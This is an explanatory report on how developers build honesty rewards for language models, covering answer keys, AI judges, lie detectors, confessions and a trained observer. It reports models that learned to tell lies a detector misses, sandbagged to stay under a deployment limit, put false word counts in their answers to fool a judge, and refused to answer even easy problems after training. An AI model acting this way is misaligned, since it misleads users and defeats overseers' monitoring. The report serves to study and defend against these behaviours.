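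Strong training can still undo the benefit of a rating that is right on average. Shapira and colleagues show that a few false answers with very high scores can eventually dominate, even if most score low. Suppose half of a model's answers are true and score 2 for honesty. Raters catch 90% of the false ones and give them 0, but find the other 10% so persuasive that they give them 4. False answers then average only 0.4, well below the true ones, but the persuasive false answers still score highest.

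| Training pressure β | Share of answers that are false |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 1 | 46% |
| 2 | 85% |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, light training reduces falsehoods, but heavier training on the same scores makes them more common than they were at the start. A developer can look for this pattern by having experts check the highest-scoring answers at several points during training. Average accuracy across all answers could be high even if the few answers that further training would make more common are false.

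## Honesty labels that do not rest on a rater's verdict

A developer can keep a separate honesty reward without relying on raters to judge what is true. The label can come from an answer key, another language model, the model's internal activity, or the model's own account of what it did wrong. These labels avoid some of the mistakes a hurried rater makes, but training on any of them can still reward an answer that only looks honest.

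### Known answers

The simplest source of these labels is a set of questions with known answers. A program compares the model's answer with the answer key, so a confident tone or an invented citation gets no credit. For example, if the question is how many electors are in the US Electoral College, the program marks 538 as correct and 270 as wrong.

The scoring also has to make admitting ignorance worth more than a wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess partly because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this scoring.

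Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has had only its initial training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach the model to abstain instead, but only if that training rewards abstaining.

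Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and an abstention earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, a guess earns on average:

p − (1 − p) × k

Guessing pays when this is above zero, which means:

p > k / (1 + k)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (k) | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues give the same rule in reverse, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a threshold of t. (They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.)

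This is the threshold given earlier for guessing under raters, (h − f)/(a − f), with a = 1, f = −k and h = 0. Raters' false positive rate varied by subject, but with an answer key every wrong answer scores −k, so the threshold is the same across subjects. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each question, so that one model could guess freely in a quiz and less readily on a medical question.

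Instead of abstaining, a model can state how sure it is. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a training method that adds a Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward can be written as:

reward = c − (q − c)²

A model with a 30% chance of being right scores an average of 0.09 if it states 30% confidence, and -0.27 if it states 90%. The best policy is to give the likeliest answer and report that answer's true chance of being right. The reward applies only to the number, though, so the sentences around it could still sound certain.

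### Claims that the key can't check

An answer key shows whether an answer is right, but not whether a model is telling the truth when it says "I don't know." The abstention in the election pair would score zero whether the model lacked the facts or was withholding them.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study reward schemes that require verification for one kind of claim but not for another. In one task, a model reads a short Python function and classifies it as correct or buggy. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails, and it receives a reward of r if a program confirms the failure. If it answers "correct", it receives b automatically. This imitates real code testing, where tests can reveal a bug but can't prove that there are none.

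Suppose the function has a bug, and the model's attempts to demonstrate bugs succeed with probability p. Trying earns p × r on average, while bluffing that the function is correct always earns b. Trying therefore pays only if:

p × r / b > 1

One of their code models succeeded in 73.5% of its attempts before this training. With r = 1, any b above 0.735 would make bluffing the better choice.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on code, logic puzzles and school maths. They counted a run as collapsed if the model gave the honest answer on at most 20% of the relevant items, and no run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. Some runs slightly below 1 also recovered, because the model got better at the checkable task before it stopped trying. To confirm this explanation, they replaced the checker with a lottery that gave rewards at random, at the model's starting success rate. In nine matched pairs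 of runs with ratios below 1, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the checker runs stayed honest and two ended in between.

Rewarding the checkable answer too heavily causes the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, the two code models learned to report bugs that weren't there, and after 100 training steps they recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74%.

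In the maths task, the unchecked answer was "I don't know". When the starting model answered, it was right about 70% of the time. Bottman and Oblomkov's published ratios imply that they tried penalties of about 3 and 9 for wrong answers. The model kept answering in the single run at the lower penalty, but in both runs at the higher one it ended up answering at most 3% of the problems. A penalty of 9 should make a model answer only when it is at least 90% sure, but this model presumably also stopped answering easy problems it could solve reliably.

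A strict penalty that makes sense in a test can therefore teach a model false modesty when a developer trains on it. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest measuring the model's success rate first, starting with a generous reward for trying, and cutting that reward once the model has improved. On the harder logic puzzles, a model trained this way stayed at least 67% honest. When the same starting model trained on the final reward from the beginning, it fell to between 4% and 15% and only partly recovered. The models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the thresholds come from a single run.

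### AI judges of factuality

Most requests have no answer key, so a developer may use another language model to judge the answer, as UltraFeedback did with GPT-4. The label then depends on what that model learned in training or can look up.

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) show how unreliable a judge's knowledge can be. They collected facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and made counterfactual versions by swapping in other names, places or dates. One dated the Battle of White Mountain, fought in 1620, to 2013. They also made fictional versions with invented names, and had language models turn all three kinds into sentences.

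They then asked two recent models, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview and Kimi K3, to label 540 of the sentences as factual, fictional or counterfactual. DeepSeek labelled 44.7% of the counterfactual sentences factual, while Kimi labelled 44.4% of the factual sentences counterfactual. If their labels had been used as an honesty reward, DeepSeek's would have rewarded nearly half the false sentences and Kimi's would have penalised nearly half the true ones.

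This test was hard because the facts were obscure and a quarter of the sentences were in Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. The judges also saw the data behind each sentence, which contained the same false names and dates. They would probably do better on a more familiar fact, such as the number of US electors. But developers most need honesty labels for claims that are hard to check, and a judge without sources has to assess those by how plausible they sound.

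The judges in the study mainly scored how faithfully each sentence followed its data, which tests groundedness. On 108 new examples, Kimi's score exactly matched the human score 71.3% of the time, and DeepSeek's did 48.1% of the time. DeepSeek had matched 54.8% of the human scores on the examples the researchers used to adjust its instructions, so a developer should test a judge on examples that weren't used to write its instructions.

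A judge can also be biased on the comparison that matters. Scoring the same texts as Kimi, DeepSeek rated counterfactual sentences lower for faithfulness than factual ones, by a margin three to four times as large as Kimi's. Kochelka and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's overall agreement with people did not reveal this bias.

Giving the judge a search tool and having it check one claim at a time should make it rely less on memory. The label then depends on the sources the judge finds, so an answer can still earn the reward by repeating a popular mistake.

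### Checking what the model knew

Answer keys and AI judges measure correctness. Identifying a lie also requires evidence of what the model knows.

One way to label honesty without a rater's verdict is to ask the model a neutral question beforehand, as the MASK benchmark does. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) extends this method to conversations with simulated customers. The model first reads a company's policy and a customer's record and answers a neutral question, such as whether the customer is entitled to a refund. It then plays a customer-service agent with a private business reason to deny the refund. The researchers score deception only where the model answered the neutral question correctly, so a false denial contradicts what the model had just said.

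They also trained on this benchmark and found that fine-tuning for honesty reduced deception when the agent had an incentive to lie. The label depends on a written policy, the model's earlier answer, and a language model that must quote the false claim from the conversation. But the check works only if the model answers the neutral question honestly. If a developer used the score directly as a reward, a model could avoid the penalty by answering that question wrong, because its later claims would no longer count as lies.

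### Lie detectors in labelling

A developer can also use a lie detector, a simple statistical classifier that estimates from the model's internal activity whether its answer is deceptive.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when a lie detector helps label preference data. They generated about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer denies it.

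They trained the detector on 5% of the examples, about 3,250, with known labels. For the rest, they simulated cheap raters who prefer convincing lies and expensive reviewers who examine any answer the detector flags. An undetected lie scored 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1.

If the detector catches a share d of lies, a randomly chosen lie earns on average:

2 × (1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

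A truthful answer earns a reward of 1, so it does better on average than a random lie once the detector catches more than a third of lies. But a model can learn which lies the detector misses and tell those instead of lying at random.

That depended heavily on the training method. Cundy and Gleave compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the model write several answers to each request and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The table shows three of their models, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

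| Training method | Lies that the detector caught | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, models became overwhelmingly deceptive once the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, even though telling the truth still earned more reward on average than a random lie. GRPO models try new answers during training and learn which ones score well, so they can find lies that the detector misses. DPO models can't do this because they learn from a fixed set of answer pairs. The DPO models' deception rate stayed under 25% with realistic detectors.

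Honesty also depended on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, GRPO models stayed honest under a strong penalty but gave undetected lies about 90% of the time under a weak one. At the weakest setting, every answer followed one template that opened with a note about responding with caution and the words "Initial reports suggest". The model had learned a careful-sounding style that got lies past the detector, so the honesty label was again rewarding answers for how they sounded.

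Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, a strong penalty for drift, training methods with little exploration, and a second detector that plays no part in training. In their data, a detector that caught about 91% of lies wrongly flagged only about 1% of truthful answers. A detector would probably do worse on ordinary conversations, where deception is less clear-cut than a direct contradiction of the background information. Cundy and Gleave also simulated the raters who labelled the preference data, so we can't tell from the experiment how a detector would affect real raters.

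Training can also leave a detector out of date. Before training a model on the easier logic puzzles, which asked whether a statement followed from given facts and rules, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple detector to the model's internal activity. They applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into claiming that statements followed when they didn't. The detector's scores still differed between statements that followed and those that didn't, so the models still represented the difference. But the scores had shifted, and with its original cutoff the detector misclassified 55% to 98% of the statements that didn't follow. A developer would have to recalibrate it against known answers.

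A lie detector also can't catch sincere mistakes, such as a wrong number of electors that the model believes.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) tests rewarding a model for admitting its faults. The model first gives its normal answer, which earns the usual reward for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and style. Another message then asks for a confession, in which the model lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, reports whether it met each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.

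A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, checking whether it lists all the goals, reports accurately on each one and covers the uncertainties. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps any reward it got by cheating and is also rewarded for the confession. The developer deliberately allows some cheating to be rewarded in order to find out about it.

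Checking a confession can be much easier than judging an answer, because judging an answer means searching for every possible fault, while a confession identifies a specific fault and can include the evidence for it. If a model admits that it never ran the Google search it claimed to have run in the election answer, the judge only has to check the log.

Honesty is also always an available option in a confession. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, give the example of a programming task so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a fake solution. Faking it pays better. Even if a false denial in the confession would also fool the judge half the time, the model can simply show how it cheated. Let h be the chance that the judge accepts an honest admission and f the chance that it accepts a false denial.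 The honest admission earns more when:

h > f

The judge can be weak, as long as honest admissions convince it more often than false denials do. Barak and colleagues expect this to be true most often for blatant, deliberate cheating, which leaves the clearest evidence. This is an assumption about the judge that a developer would have to test on each kind of task.

The researchers tested the idea with a judge that was bad at counting. They asked the model for texts with set numbers of words in each sentence, and used the same judge to score both the answers and the confessions. The sentences in one letter were supposed to alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the required number in brackets after each sentence, including "(12)" after a sentence of 20 words.

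As training went on, the model's answers more often fooled the judge into missing that they broke the rules. Over the same period, the model's confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly 100% of its failures. In its confession for the letter, it reported that it had labelled the sentences with word counts they did not meet.

This is the strongest evidence for confessions, because the same judge produced opposite results for the two rewards. But the fault was unusually easy to admit and confirm, because the model's reasoning already included a caveat that the counts might not be exact, and anyone can count the words in one sentence. A false causal claim about elections would be harder for the model to recognise and for the judge to confirm.

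OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As worded, this is a share of all cases, so a model that rarely misbehaved would score low even if it rarely confessed. If the model broke its instructions half the time, for instance, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of its violations.

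### What confessions miss

Most of the missed confessions that OpenAI examined happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This seriously limits the use of confessions for factual honesty, because a model that wrongly believes there are 270 US presidential electors will sincerely report that its answer was accurate. Confessions can reveal invented actions and statements the model knew were false, but they can't replace fact-checking.

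A confession also covers only what the developer asks about, so Barak and colleagues warn that a model might answer honestly and never mention a problem nobody thought to ask about. In many of their tests, another model detected what had influenced an answer better from the original reasoning than from the confession.

On most of Barak and colleagues' tests, confession training made the model more likely to state plainly that its misbehaviour had caused it to fail an objective. On a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), the confessions seemed to get worse. The model was told that its developer would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it was trying to stay below the limit. The researchers consider these cases borderline, but the missing motive matters to a developer because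 without it the admission looks like an ordinary mistake.

A small independent reproduction with Qwen3-8B found a similar improvement on the word-count task. Over 100 training steps, the model's confessions became more honest while most of its answers still contained false word counts. A program that counted the words scored the confessions, so the reproduction doesn't test whether a weak judge is enough. The prompt also included an instruction to write a count after each sentence, because the model didn't learn to do this on its own.

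The reproduction helps explain why confessions fail. When models without confession training had to number every word before confessing, most of the incorrect confessions disappeared. Apparently, the models had been failing to check their work more than hiding the result. The trained model's confessions stayed honest under mild pressure to look successful, but when it was instructed to claim full compliance whatever the truth, it admitted only about 3% of its failures.

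### A trained observer

A confession comes from the same assistant that gave the answer. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes how to train a separate role, called an observer, within the same model. The observer can access the assistant's internal computation and answers questions about the assistant's behaviour in the third person.

Its training labels come from what the assistant actually does. For some questions, the observer reads a user's request and predicts something about the assistant's response, and the researchers check the prediction against several real responses. For others, the researchers secretly tell the assistant to adopt a trait, such as speaking like a pirate, and the observer has to explain the resulting answer without seeing the instruction.

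The researchers built an observer into Qwen3.6-27B and compared it with other ways of detecting misbehaviour such as flattery, lying and cheating on coding tasks. They measured each method by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random case of misbehaviour higher than a random innocent case, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Method | Average AUROC over five tests |
|---|---|
| Trained observer | 0.907 |
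| The same training without a separate role | 0.877 |
| Honesty training for the assistant | 0.864 |
| Another model reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

The observer did modestly better than honesty training, and the gap narrows (0.907 against 0.884) when the honesty-trained assistant is also told to be honest. The honesty training used general examples of honest behaviour, so this isn't a comparison with OpenAI's confession reward. The researchers tested only one model, and the set for cheating on code had just 40 cases. When the observer reasoned before answering, its average fell to 0.823, about the same as a larger outside model's.

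Access to the assistant's internal computation seems to matter. Two larger models trained on the same questions without that access scored only 0.684 and 0.647. Observer training also changed the assistant. When the researchers asked the retrained assistant directly about its behaviour, the AUROC rose from 0.776 to 0.892, but they couldn't tell whether it had become better at reporting its behaviour or had changed in ways that made misbehaviour easier to detect.

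*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* recommends against using the observer's reports as the honesty reward, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer, much as Cundy and Gleave's models learned to evade the lie detector. A developer can instead keep the observer out of training and use it to check whether a model that earns a high honesty reward is still misleading people.
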